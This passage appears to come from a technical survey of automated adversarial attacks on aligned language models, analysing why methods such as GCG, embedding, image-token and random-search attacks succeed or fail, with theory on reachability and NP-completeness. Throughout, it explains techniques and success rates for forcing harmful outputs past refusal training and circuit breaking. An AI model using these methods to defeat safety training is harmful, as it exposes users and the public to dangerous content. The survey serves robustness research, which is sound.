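Rando and colleagues conclude that images outperform text, and they estimate that a successful image took less than half as much computation as a successful GCG attack. However, they compared images that skip the real tokenizer with text that doesn't. When both had to use real tokens, GCG did better. The images' success with the real tokenizer also depended on the softmax temperature used for the mixtures. At a temperature of 6, 47.5% of the images still worked, but only 7.8% did at 8, and none did at 1 or 10.

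The images probably did worse than GCG with real tokens because an image optimised for smooth vectors often becomes the wrong set of tokens. It may also matter that an image can't produce every combination of codebook entries, and that Chameleon may respond differently to image tokens than to text. A lack of capacity can't explain the result. The shortcut to mixtures chooses among 16,384 entries, or 14 bits, at each position, so the 1,024 image tokens hold about 14,000 bits. GCG's 20 text tokens hold only about 320 bits, and those were enough for 63.8% of the requests.

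Continuous attacks mostly failed in one case in the experiment. After Rando and colleagues applied circuit breaking to Chameleon, the images succeeded on 0% and 3.8% of the requests, even with the shortcuts in place, and GCG succeeded on 10%. Schwinn and colleagues had reached 100% on other models with the same defence, but their attack could set the embeddings freely, ran for 2,000 steps instead of 500 and had 20 chances to succeed. A continuous attack can therefore also fail, either because it misses solutions or because the model has fewer that the attack can reach.

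#### Searching through the real tokenizer

Rando and colleagues' images failed partly because the attack did not use the real tokens during optimisation. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* by using a straight-through estimator. The model runs on the real tokens, but the gradient calculation treats the step that chooses each token as if it left its input unchanged. The attacker uses this approximate gradient to adjust the pixels.

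One of the models Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked combines UniTok, a recent image tokenizer, with a language model based on Llama-2-7B. Its average accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell from 66.9% to 10.0% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps, and to 6.4% with up to 4 steps. Making a model write an exact sentence chosen by the attacker is much harder than making it give any wrong answer, but the attack did this too in several examples, where the model described an image with, for example, a false report of a financial crash. The researchers don't give a success rate for these targeted attacks.

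Their defence shows that this vulnerability depends on how developers train the tokenizer. They retrained only the part that turns pixels into vectors, so that altered images would produce nearly the same vectors as the originals. Against the largest alterations tested, accuracy rose from 6.4% to as much as 40.0%. The version that reached 40.0% was less accurate on unaltered images, dropping from 66.9% to 57.5%. The retrained tokenizer also resisted the targeted attacks in the examples shown.

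The straight-through method is almost the same as PEZ. But PEZ failed completely in Zou and colleagues' comparison of text attacks, while the image version worked well on a model that also reads discrete tokens. The tasks differ in difficulty, and an image provides many more tokens to adjust. The codebook may also help, because developers train it together with the image encoder, usually with the same straight-through approximation. A small step from one codebook entry toward another is therefore more likely to have the effect that the gradient predicts than a similar step in a text model's embedding table, which nobody trains for that purpose.

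## What goes wrong in the search over tokens?

A search can miss an adversarial sequence that exists because the gradient often predicts poorly what a token swap will do. An attack can also lose its solution when it turns optimised vectors into tokens, get stuck because it changes only one token at a time, or make the model begin with an opening that doesn't lead to the unwanted answer. It can also settle on tokens that become different tokens when someone types them as text. Experiments that changed only the gradient or only the loss have shown that each causes failures. The evidence for the other problems is less direct.

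### The gradient describes only nearby embeddings

HotFlip's estimate assumes that the loss follows a straight line from the current token to the new one. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, and the loss is (e − 1)². The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The attack has to choose between a token at 0.9 and a token at 4:

| Candidate token | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
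|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.8 | −0.99 |
| 4 | −8 | +8 |

The estimate ranks the token at 4 first, although swapping to it would raise the loss from 1 to 9. Swapping to the token at 0.9 would lower the loss to 0.01. The estimate follows a straight line that keeps falling, but the real loss curve turns upwards at 1. In this example, the error equals the square of the distance between the current token and its replacement, so the estimate is least reliable for distant tokens, which also get its most extreme predictions.

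An embedding attack can avoid this problem by moving from 0 to 0.1, recomputing the slope and continuing, but a text attack has to jump straight to another token.

GCG partly compensates by running the model on its candidates. If it tested the token at 4, it would measure the higher loss and could choose a different swap. Ciosek and colleagues rely on this when they replace the gradient with a prediction, which doesn't have to be exact because the attack chooses its swap by the true loss. But measuring true losses only helps the attack reject bad candidates. A good token with a poor estimate never reaches the shortlist, so the attack never tests it.

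*ADAPT* measured how well the estimate picks out useful swaps in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The task was to find short prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature, a direction in the model's internal activations that responds to a certain kind of text. One feature, for example, responds to words like "bit" and "little". The study replayed two GCG searches for each of 50 features and tested extra swaps along the way, drawn at random from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. Tokens near the top of this shortlist were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top.

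The estimate was more informative across the whole vocabulary, where tokens with better estimates helped more often. It can therefore narrow the vocabulary to a promising part, but it predicts poorly which of those tokens will work. The study also tested tokens to which Gemma gave a high probability at the position being tested. Many of the useful ones had mediocre estimates. Some, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, had estimates among the worst in the vocabulary, so GCG would never have tried them.

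Activating a feature is a different task from forcing a target string, so the pattern may not hold for attacks on aligned models. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about those attacks, because it changes only how GCG computes its gradient.

Li and colleagues changed how the gradient passes back through the network's blocks, each of which computes an update and adds it to the block's input. The gradient can travel back through the update or directly through the addition. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these two parts pointed in conflicting directions in most blocks, so Li and colleagues halved the part that passes through the updates. On 100 harmful requests, the share of attacks that produced the exact target string rose from 54% to 72%, and the share of answers that a judge model classified as harmful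 rose from 38% to 62%. When they weakened the direct part instead, both rates fell to zero.

They also changed random tokens in the input and traced the effect through the network. Most of the effect on the loss travelled along the direct route, which explains why a gradient that emphasises this route gives better predictions. With a second modification of the gradient, the attack produced the exact target for 87% of requests.

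On at least 18 of the 100 requests, GCG missed a solution that the first modified version could find. The two attacks differed only in their gradients, so this is strong evidence that gradient error causes failures. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) suggest gradient error as a possible explanation for why GCG succeeded on 25% of requests against Llama-3-8B but on none against a version with compressed weights.

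### Projection can undo an attack

GCG and ARCA use real tokens throughout. An attack that optimises free vectors must eventually replace them with tokens, and this projection can undo everything the optimisation achieved.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, tried to keep reasoning models from finishing their answers. They trained a single vector, placed in front of a maths problem, to make the model write a word such as "Wait" or "But" after each step. They tested it on R1-Llama, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 50 problems from a standard collection. With the vector, the model was still writing when it reached the 4,000-token limit on every problem. Without it, the model reached the limit on 2% of the problems, and its answers averaged 921 tokens.

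Zhang and colleagues then replaced the vector with the nearest token in the embedding table. The loss returned to about the level it had before training.

Several remedies failed. One was to add random noise during training, which should produce a vector that still works after a small displacement. Training succeeded even with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of the numbers in the embedding table, but the loss after projection stayed high at every noise level. Another remedy was to project the vector every 300 steps and then continue training. The loss jumped at each projection, and the jumps did not get smaller. Other ways of measuring distance didn't help either.

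An adversarial vector can still work after a lot of random noise is added but fail after projection to the nearest token, possibly because random noise mostly points in directions that have little to do with the attack. Projection removes the entire difference between the vector and the nearest token, and the attack may depend on that difference.

Zhang and colleagues eventually avoided projection by overwriting a token's embedding with their vector. The 100% success rates they report for four models therefore come from tampering with the models, not from a text attack.

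The experiment also doesn't show that projection missed a token that would have worked. The attack used only one token position, and perhaps none of the roughly 128,000 tokens in R1-Llama's vocabulary has the same effect as the vector. Testing every token would settle this.

#### Why the nearest token can be unrelated

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, explain why a vector's nearest token can be a poor substitute for it. Each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors in the region of embedding space around it. A deep network can treat these vectors very differently, because its many layers can turn a small difference in the input into a large difference in the output.

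To demonstrate this, Khashabi and colleagues trained vectors that made a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters perform five classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. An extra term in the loss pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences. On four of the tasks, the tokens nearest the vectors overlapped with the unrelated text by 94% or more on average, and on the fifth by 86%. Yet the vectors still did their original tasks almost as well as vectors trained without the extra term, with average accuracy falling by between 0.6% and 2.3%, depending on the task.

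One set of vectors projected exactly to a line of computer code, yet it rated film reviews about as well as unconstrained vectors did. Vectors that projected to a correct description of their task performed it no better than vectors that projected to unrelated texts. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones.

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately trained the vectors to project to the wrong text, so their results show that projection can lose all the relevant information, but not how often this happens by accident. They add that optimising a mixture of tokens doesn't avoid the problem, because a mixture is also a point in the embedding space. GBDA's mixtures can therefore fail in the same way.

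Small changes to an embedding may disappear completely when it is converted back to a token. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered the embeddings of ordinary text in Llama 3.2 3B, limiting the total change to a distance of 0.1. When they replaced each altered vector with its nearest token, they got back the original text on all six tasks. Such small changes can still do considerable damage, and in robustness tests that mostly used the same limit, one model's average score fell from 55.2 to 37.5.

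Projection therefore turns vectors that work into tokens that don't, which can explain failures of attacks that optimise vectors or mixtures. It can't explain why ARCA missed solutions on the GPT-2 tests, because ARCA doesn't use projection.

### One-token changes can get stuck

Suppose an attacker controls the two tokens just before the output and wants the model to write "City". The current tokens are "Los" and "Angeles". With invented losses, the options might look like this:

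| First token | Second token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Los | Angeles | 3.0 |
| New | Angeles | 4.5 |
| Los | York | 3.8 |
| New | York | 0.7 |

Changing either token alone raises the loss, but changing both lowers it to 0.7. If no other single-token swap helps, "Los Angeles" is a local optimum, and a search that accepts only improvements will stay there however long it runs. A better gradient wouldn't help, because even computing the true loss of every single-token swap would reveal no improvement.

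The attack can't feasibly test every change to two tokens at once. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 475 billion such changes, compared with a million single-token swaps.

GCG might get from "Los Angeles" to "New York" through "Los York", because it moves to the best of its 512 candidates even if they all raise the loss. However, it may select a different first swap that raises the loss by less, or its second swap may lead back to "Los Angeles".

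If searches often get stuck, their results should depend heavily on chance. *ADAPT* tested this by running GCG three times from each of two starting prompts for 50 features, most of them difficult. Among runs with the same starting prompt, the gap between the best and worst final activations was typically 20% of the strongest activation that the feature reached on ordinary text. The starting prompt also mattered, because one written by the model led to better results than random tokens in 62% of comparisons. These results are consistent with local optima, but runs that had not finished could also end at different activations.

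#### Several short searches instead of a long one

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, tested whether a search should explore more widely. They searched for one sequence that would work on many requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 20 requests for the search and 200 for the test. Ordinary GCG made 500 updates in a single run. Their method, BOSS, made 30 updates in each of ten runs, then continued the four most promising results for 50 more updates each, for the same total. BOSS raised the success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%. On seven other models, the average success rate of the resulting sequences rose from 52.5% to 69.7%.

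BOSS found a better sequence that the long run had missed, partly by searching more broadly, but much of the gain depended on its rule for choosing between sequences. Ordinary GCG compares their average loss over all requests, whereas BOSS also uses the number of requests with a low loss and the loss on the hardest half. The success rate was 55.0% when Xiao and colleagues used the new rule only to pick the four runs to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only for the final choice.

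A separate comparison kept the total at 500 updates and varied the number of initial runs. Several runs generally worked better than one, and around ten was often best, but adding more didn't always help. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of breadth, although it measured success on the seven other models instead of the one under attack. BOSS also took 195 minutes and GCG took 471 for the same number of updates, which is strange and means the two searches may have differed in other ways.

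Removing only the resets from SODA made it recover far fewer inputs, which is cleaner evidence that resets can help. But resets and restarts can help even a search that was never trapped, by giving it another chance after an unlucky series of swaps.

Local optima are therefore a plausible cause of many failures, but these experiments don't isolate them. A more direct test would be to take the final sequence of a failed search and measure the loss after every possible single-token swap. If no swap lowered the loss but a known solution had a lower loss, the search must have been stuck in a local optimum. This test would take about as much compute as four standard GCG runs.

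### A low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer

An attack can also lower the loss and still fail. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) points out that GCG assumes the first few tokens of an answer determine how it continues. Earlier embedding attacks on Llama-2 produced answers that began by agreeing to a request and then refused it.

In an example from Geisler and colleagues, GCG found a sequence that made Gemma 1.1 7B assign the target opening a probability of more than 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. A better search for the same target wouldn't necessarily help, because it would only make the opening more probable.

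An attack can also succeed with only a small drop in the standard loss. In one attack on Llama 3 8B that used a different objective, a randomly sampled answer became harmful at step 7, and the model's most probable answer became harmful at step 17. The loss on the standard opening fell slightly at first, then rose after the attack had succeeded. A search guided by that loss would have scored those later sequences as worse.

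#### Optimising for the whole answer

Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed target with the probability that the model's answer is harmful. A second language model, the judge, gives each answer y a score R(y) between 0 and 1. The attack looks for the input x that produces the highest average score over all the answers the model might give.

The difficulty is that the model picks its tokens at random from its probabilities, and no useful gradient passes through a random choice. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, solves this with the following identity:

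$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

The left side is the gradient of the average score, which the attack needs. The right side requires only the scores of some sampled answers and the gradients of their log-probabilities, and the attack can compute those gradients just as it does for a fixed target string. The two sides are equal because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm.

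The attack weights each answer by its score minus the average score of the others. Suppose one of four answers scores 1 and the other three score 0. The first gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, and each of the others gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The attack then looks for swaps that make the first answer more probable and the others less probable. If all four scores were equal, every weight would be zero, so Geisler and colleagues add a small correction that moves the search away from the current answers if they are all harmless and towards them if they are all harmful.

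The attack uses up to four answers per step: the usual agreeing opening, a random answer from the model, the model's most probable answer and the most probable harmful answer found so far, if there is one. The judge's scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, which gives the search little guidance, so the attack also scores the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each answer.

Geisler and colleagues added these answers one at a time in a test on Llama 3 8B. The standard opening alone gave a success rate of 35%, and adding a random answer hardly changed it. Adding earlier harmful answers raised it to 56%, and adding the most probable answer raised it to 73%. The gain therefore came mainly from adapting the target to what the model writes.

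The table shows success rates on 200 harmful requests. PGD is a continuous relaxation that optimises mixtures of tokens.

| Model | GCG, standard loss | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, standard loss | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

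On Llama 3 8B, GCG with the standard loss failed on 65% of the requests. With the new objective, it found a successful sequence for at least 58% of those. When the same model was defended with circuit breaking, the new objective raised the success rate from 2% to 23%. The rate reached 50% when the attack used harmful answers from the undefended model as its starting targets, but this figure covers only the requests for which an earlier attack had produced such an answer.

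The GCG figures may be somewhat too high because the same judge guided the attack and scored its results, and a search can find responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes. For PGD, Geisler and colleagues used one judge to guide the attack and another to score it. The gains were still large on both Gemma models, though small on Llama 2.

#### Separating the objective from the gradient

GCG uses its objective twice, first to propose swaps through the gradient and then to choose among them. Geisler and colleagues varied these two steps separately on Llama 3 8B. Replacing gradient-based proposals with random ones always made the results worse, but random proposals still beat ordinary GCG by a large margin when the new objective was used to choose among them. The standard gradient also worked well when paired with the new objective in this way.

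In this experiment, correcting the objective helped more than using a gradient at all. Li and colleagues got large gains on Llama-2-7B-Chat from a better gradient while keeping the standard objective. These results are compatible because a poor gradient and a flawed objective can both limit the same attack.

The mismatch between loss and harm can't explain the failures on the GPT-2 tests, where the only task was to produce the target. It matters when researchers use the opening of a response as a proxy for harmful behaviour. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to concentrate on preventing the standard openings, since most attacks aim for them. A model could then look robust to GCG but remain vulnerable to attacks that lead to other harmful answers.

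### Some tokens change when they become text

A chatbot user submits text, which the tokenizer splits into tokens. Guo and colleagues found with GBDA that some token sequences change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. Even the number of tokens can change. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "doesn't" into two tokens, but an attack could spell it with three: "does", "n" and "'t". If someone typed the resulting text, GPT-2 would receive the two-token version, and every later token would shift one position earlier.

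If the three-token version had a very low loss but the two-token version had a high one, the attack would have found a real adversarial sequence that a user could not enter as text. Longer sequences are more likely to have this problem because a single affected token can change the input.

An attack can check that each candidate survives retokenization by converting it to text, tokenizing it again and discarding it if its tokens have changed. This guarantees that the final sequence survives, but it leaves fewer swaps to choose from. It can also make the search more likely to get stuck in a local optimum. Suppose a search has to change two tokens to reach a good sequence, and the sequence after the first change doesn't survive retokenization. The check would then block that route even if the starting and final sequences both survive.

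Another option is to compute the loss only after the conversion to text, as Turbal and colleagues do. The attack then measures the loss on the input the model would receive. But if the conversion changes the tokens, a gradient computed for the original tokens describes a different sequence, so this approach best suits attacks that don't use gradients to propose swaps.

Retokenization plausibly explains some failures, but how much it matters probably depends on the tokenizer and the kind of sequence the attack produces. A researcher could isolate its effect by running the same search for the same number of forward passes, with and without a check that each sequence keeps the same tokens when decoded to text and tokenized again. Without this comparison, success rates from studies that send tokens directly to the model are not comparable with those from studies that require the attack to work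 as text.

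## Does a successful embedding attack mean that a text attack exists, and how hard is it to find?

At the end of their 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack may be able to make an aligned language model produce harmful output. They cited image attacks, which had shown that some input vectors lead to harmful output, and the GPT-2 tests, which had shown that text attacks miss solutions that exist. In their abstract, they made the stronger suggestion that better text attacks might control text-only models as fully as image attacks control models that accept images. They called their evidence strong but said they could not prove the conjecture.

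The second reason explains how a text attack could fail even if adversarial sequences exist. It doesn't show that an aligned model has any, because the GPT-2 tests had solutions by design. The case for existence therefore depends on the first reason, which is incomplete because the successful vectors found by image and embedding attacks may not match any text.

### Vectors that match no text

A successful embedding attack does not guarantee that a text attack exists. Suppose a developer adds a check to the start of a network. If every input vector matches a row of the embedding table, the model refuses harmful requests, and otherwise it complies. Embedding attacks on this model would always succeed even though no text attack could. Nobody builds models this way, but the example shows that inferring a text attack from an embedding attack requires evidence about trained models.

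A successful text attack, however, does imply that an embedding attack exists. Every token sequence is also a sequence of vectors, so freely chosen embeddings can do anything that text of the same length can do. For ordinary prompts, *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) likewise treats the performance of optimised embeddings as an upper bound on that of discrete prompts.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) measured how far an embedding attack strayed from real tokens. The attack was meant to weaken the steering of a model, MANCELLE-3B, towards a chosen concept. This model has 15 vectors for each token, made up of the usual input embedding and 14 value embeddings. When the attack could set all 15 freely, it reduced the strength of the steering from 1.33 to 0.38. More than a third of the numbers in the resulting value embeddings lay outside the range spanned by all real tokens. In a smaller test, the attack could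 set only the input embedding, which determined the other 14 vectors. The strength then fell only from 1.41 to 1.08. The attack therefore worked mainly through vectors unlike those of any real token. Most language models have only one vector per token, so the effect may be smaller in them.

#### Why working vectors exist in almost any model

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, give a more general reason for caution. They prove that a standard transformer can produce any output vectors if someone can choose its input vectors freely. Each block of the network normalises its input, computes an update from the result, and adds the update to the original input:

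$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The output of the normalisation, LN, is bounded however large x is, so the update f is bounded too. In one dimension, suppose the block adds an update between −5 and 5 to its input, and we want an output of 100. An input of 94 gives at most 99, and an input of 106 gives at least 101. The output changes continuously with the input, so some input between 94 and 106 gives exactly 100. For vectors, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead. Since every block can produce any output, so can a stack of blocks.

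The proof applies no matter how developers trained the model, so even a model that answered every possible text safely would have input vectors that lead to harmful output. We therefore can't infer from the existence of such vectors whether an aligned model has an adversarial token sequence.

The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the vectors at every position and that all the outputs are read from a single run of the network. But in a real embedding attack, the attacker usually controls only some positions, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks through prompts, and that a suitable input may exist even if no one can find it efficiently. They did find an input for GPT-2 whose output decoded to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training.

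### What short prompts can reach

Experiments with real tokens give more direct evidence. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested which tokens a prompt can make a language model write next. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues took excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens to put in front. They counted a token as reachable if the prompt made it the model's most probable next token. For prompts of one to three tokens, they used a greedy search that builds the prompt backwards from the excerpt. If that failed, they ran GCG with prompts of four, six, eight and then ten tokens.

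| Target token | Models | Share reached with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token that follows in the original text | Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b, Llama-7b | over 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b, Llama-7b | at least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking, with equal probability | Falcon-7b | 46.4% |

The first result is the least surprising, because the original next token is often probable already. The last is the most relevant to attacks, because their targets usually start out very improbable. A prompt of four tokens or fewer made some of the least probable next tokens the most probable. Among the targets that the search reached, a token's original rank had little effect on the prompt length needed. A low initial probability is therefore weak evidence that a target is unreachable.

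The search failed on more than half of the randomly chosen targets, but GCG may have missed prompts that work, and Bhargava and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what is reachable. With the 65,536-token vocabulary they give for Falcon, there are about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts and only 65,536 possible next tokens, so we can't rule out any of these targets by counting prompts. The experiments covered only single output tokens from models without alignment training, so they don't show that prompts can overcome a trained refusal.

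Bhargava and colleagues also derived a condition under which no prompt can work, though only for a single attention layer. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Its output is a weighted average of contributions from the fixed text and from the prompt. Let r be the size of the component of the fixed text's own output that points away from the desired direction. The desired output is unreachable with k prompt tokens if

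$$r > k\gamma$$

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of an embedding. In other words, k tokens can cancel only a limited amount of the fixed text's influence. A longer prompt can cancel more, so fewer outputs are ruled out. The condition also covers embeddings of limited size, not just real tokens. But a language model has many attention layers with other computations between them, and the theorem doesn't show that any output is unreachable for a whole model.

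### Some tasks have no solution in text

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a limit on hard prompts, which are prompts made of real tokens, that applies to whole transformers. In their setting, a task is a list of questions with a required answer to each, and a single prompt placed before every question has to make all the answers probable. The prompt's length may grow polynomially with the length of the answers, for example as the square or cube of that length. They show that for some lists of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted in this way to give every possible set of answers.

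The proof needs only two questions of equal length whose answers are identical except for the last token. For example, the answers could be the same thousand tokens followed by "red" for one question and "blue" for the other. There are only finitely many prompts of up to N tokens, and each can make only finitely many pairs of answers probable enough. But there are infinitely many pairs of answers, so for any N, some pairs need a prompt longer than N.

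A long prompt creates a different problem. When the model has to choose between "red" and "blue", its input consists of a long prompt, a short question and the long answer so far. Attention averages over all of these tokens, so the question's influence shrinks towards zero as the rest grows. The model then gives "red" almost the same probability after both questions, and likewise "blue", so it can't make "red" very probable after one question and "blue" very probable after the other. In the proof, these two probabilities add up to at most 1.1, so the average loss is at least −ln 0.55, or about 0.60.

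The counting step doesn't work for embeddings, because even one position allows infinitely many vectors. Other researchers had already proved that optimised embeddings can make a transformer reproduce any finite dataset, although Yu and colleagues note that those proofs use different settings. Yu and colleagues also prove that if the answers have a maximum length, then for most lists of questions someone could build a transformer that gives any set of answers when it receives the right text prompt.

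An attacker usually has a much easier task than the one in the impossibility proof, because the attacker needs one harmful answer, not different answers to two questions. A long prompt may even help by reducing the question's effect on the answer. Yu and colleagues prove that when the answer is longer than the question, a sufficiently long prompt that produces the answer for one question produces it almost as reliably for other questions with the same length and last token.

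When the target is a single answer, the counting argument that limits one-token prompts also limits any prompt shorter than the answer. Five-token prompts for GPT-2 can make at most one in 3 × 10²³ ten-token answers more than 50% likely. However, nearly all ten-token answers are random strings that no attacker would want. The argument also doesn't show which answers are out of reach, and it sets no such limit for a 20-token attack on a ten-token target.

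### Deciding whether a prompt exists is NP-complete

Even if an adversarial sequence exists, finding it may take too long. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Here, checking a prompt means running the model on it. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most experts believe none exists.

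The proof translates 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete, into a search for a prompt. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives. For example:

$$(A \text{ or } B \text{ or not } C) \text{ and } (\text{not } A \text{ or not } B \text{ or } C)$$

Setting A and C to true and B to false satisfies both conditions. With three variables there are only eight combinations to try, but each additional variable doubles that number.

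The translation works as follows:

1. Create a vocabulary with one token for each variable and one for each condition.
2. Let the prompt represent a choice of values. A variable is true if its token makes up a large enough share of the text, and false if its token is absent. In the example, the prompt would repeat the tokens for A and C many times and leave out B.
3. Build a transformer whose attention layer computes each token's share of the text.
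4. Make the token for the first condition the question, and the tokens for all the remaining conditions, in order, the required answer.
5. Set the other weights so that the model moves on to the next condition only if the prompt satisfies the current one. After the last condition, it stops.

The model gives the complete answer a probability of at least one half only if the prompt represents values that satisfy every condition. A fast way to decide whether such a prompt exists would therefore also solve 3-SAT. (Solutions in which all the variables have the same value need a separate check, but that takes little time.)

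This construction uses only one question and one answer, so the difficulty doesn't come from making one prompt work for many questions. The problem is also NP-complete when the model always writes its most probable token, as in many attack experiments.

#### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the problem is hard for some transformers built specifically to represent 3-SAT problems, but not that it is hard for models trained on text. Practical 3-SAT instances are often much easier than the worst case, and modern programs routinely solve very large ones. Yu and colleagues also say that their results on finding the best prompt don't extend to methods that stop at a local optimum, as most gradient-based searches do.

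An attacker doesn't need the best prompt, or a method that works on every transformer. Solutions could also be common in trained models even though the general problem is NP-complete, so random guessing might find one quickly.

The result is more informative about proving safety. An adversarial sequence is a short proof that one exists, because anyone can check it by running the model, but there is no known general way to give a comparably short proof that none exists.

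### Random search on four aligned models

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, tested how hard the search is on trained models. They removed the harmful request and any hand-written instructions, so the user message consisted only of 100 tokens chosen by the attack. For each of 50 requests from the standard AdvBench collection, the attack tried to make the model begin its reply with the opening of a harmful answer. The tokens therefore had to supply the subject of the answer as well as overcome the model's tendency to refuse.

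The search started with 100 exclamation marks and didn't use gradients. It went through the positions in order, tried five random tokens at each, and kept the best one if it lowered the loss. It could evaluate the loss 100,000 times, enough for 200 passes and 1,000 random tokens per position. Those 1,000 tokens are less than 1% of Qwen-2.5-7B's vocabulary.

On all four models, the average loss fell close to zero within about 50,000 evaluations. To check whether the final sequences forced the openings, Rando and Vaiter counted how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's opening into the target. The median was near zero on every model, so the models usually produced the target or something very close to it. Gemma had more cases with large differences than the other models.

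Rando and Vaiter also had another language model judge the answers produced during the search. They counted an attack as successful if any answer received the maximum score for both harmfulness and coherence with the target.

| Model | Success rate | Average evaluations needed for a success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 62% | 33,536 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 |
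| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 |

With only 50 targets, chance could explain the differences between the first three models, but Mistral was clearly easier to attack. The number of evaluations varied greatly between targets, with standard deviations of about 28,000 to 35,000. As in the embedding attacks on Llama-2, checking many answers per target may have raised the success rates somewhat.

The setup may explain why these results differ from those in *Claudini*, where random search hardly lowered the loss on Qwen and Llama-2. *Claudini* allowed only 15 tokens and used random strings as targets, while Rando and Vaiter allowed 100 tokens and used ordinary sentences, to which language models assign much higher probability. When they compared lengths from 10 to 200 tokens, 100 worked best overall. With 200 tokens, the loss was slightly lower, but on some models the openings matched the targets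 less closely.

The longer sequences may also have made local optima less of a problem. Swapping a single token usually changed the loss only slightly, which suggests that the effect was spread over many tokens. A search can then improve steadily in small steps.

#### How much harder than a suffix search?

In an ordinary suffix search, the attacker writes the harmful request and optimises only a short sequence after it, typically about 20 tokens. Rando and Vaiter compare their results with an earlier attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, which used a similar random search with a carefully written prompt template. That attack succeeded on 100% of the same requests and models, with far fewer evaluations.

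Rando and Vaiter conclude that meaningful text makes the search easier. This is plausible, but they did not rerun the suffix attack. The earlier attack had both the request and a template, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. They leave to future work the question of how much better GCG would do than random search on their task.

They call the sequences they found natural backdoors, triggers that arose during training without anyone planting them. As evidence, they show that the models assign these sequences extremely low probability compared with normal text. But the same would be true of almost any random string of tokens, so this doesn't show where the sequences' effect comes from. It does suggest that a simple filter for improbable text could block many of them. Retokenizing the text might also change some of the sequences.

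### How far has the conjecture been borne out?

Taken literally, the conjecture is true if any improved text attack makes any aligned model produce harmful output. GCG did this to Vicuna within a month. The junking study shows that, on four other aligned models, an attack can succeed on more than half of its targets without gradients or meaningful text. Each success produces a working token sequence, so the gap between vectors and text doesn't matter for these cases.

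The evidence that text attacks can match the control of image attacks is weaker. Attacks with hand-written templates have succeeded on every request in tests on models such as Llama-2 and Mistral, but a person wrote much of the prompt, so the search alone doesn't explain their success. Among automatic attacks, even GCG with an objective that scores the whole answer failed on 5% to 44% of requests, depending on the model.

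The gap still matters for models with stronger defences. On versions of Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, embedding attacks succeeded every time, while the same improved version of GCG succeeded on 23% of requests in a separate test. Adversarial text may exist for many of the remaining requests, but the embedding results can't establish that.

Rando and Vaiter tested only open models with about seven billion parameters and no added defences, and left larger and proprietary models to future work. The conjecture is therefore well supported for small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. Evidence from text attacks is needed to show whether it holds for larger or better-defended models, because neither the theorems nor successful embedding attacks can establish that.

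## Can embedding attacks stand in for text attacks when a model is evaluated?

A successful embedding attack doesn't prove that adversarial text exists, but it could be a useful warning, because text attacks can greatly underestimate how badly a model can behave. An evaluator who has the weights can attack the model's embeddings, activations or weights directly, which gives more freedom than changing the text. If these attacks usually do at least as much damage as text attacks, a model that withstands them is probably also safe from text attacks that nobody has invented yet.

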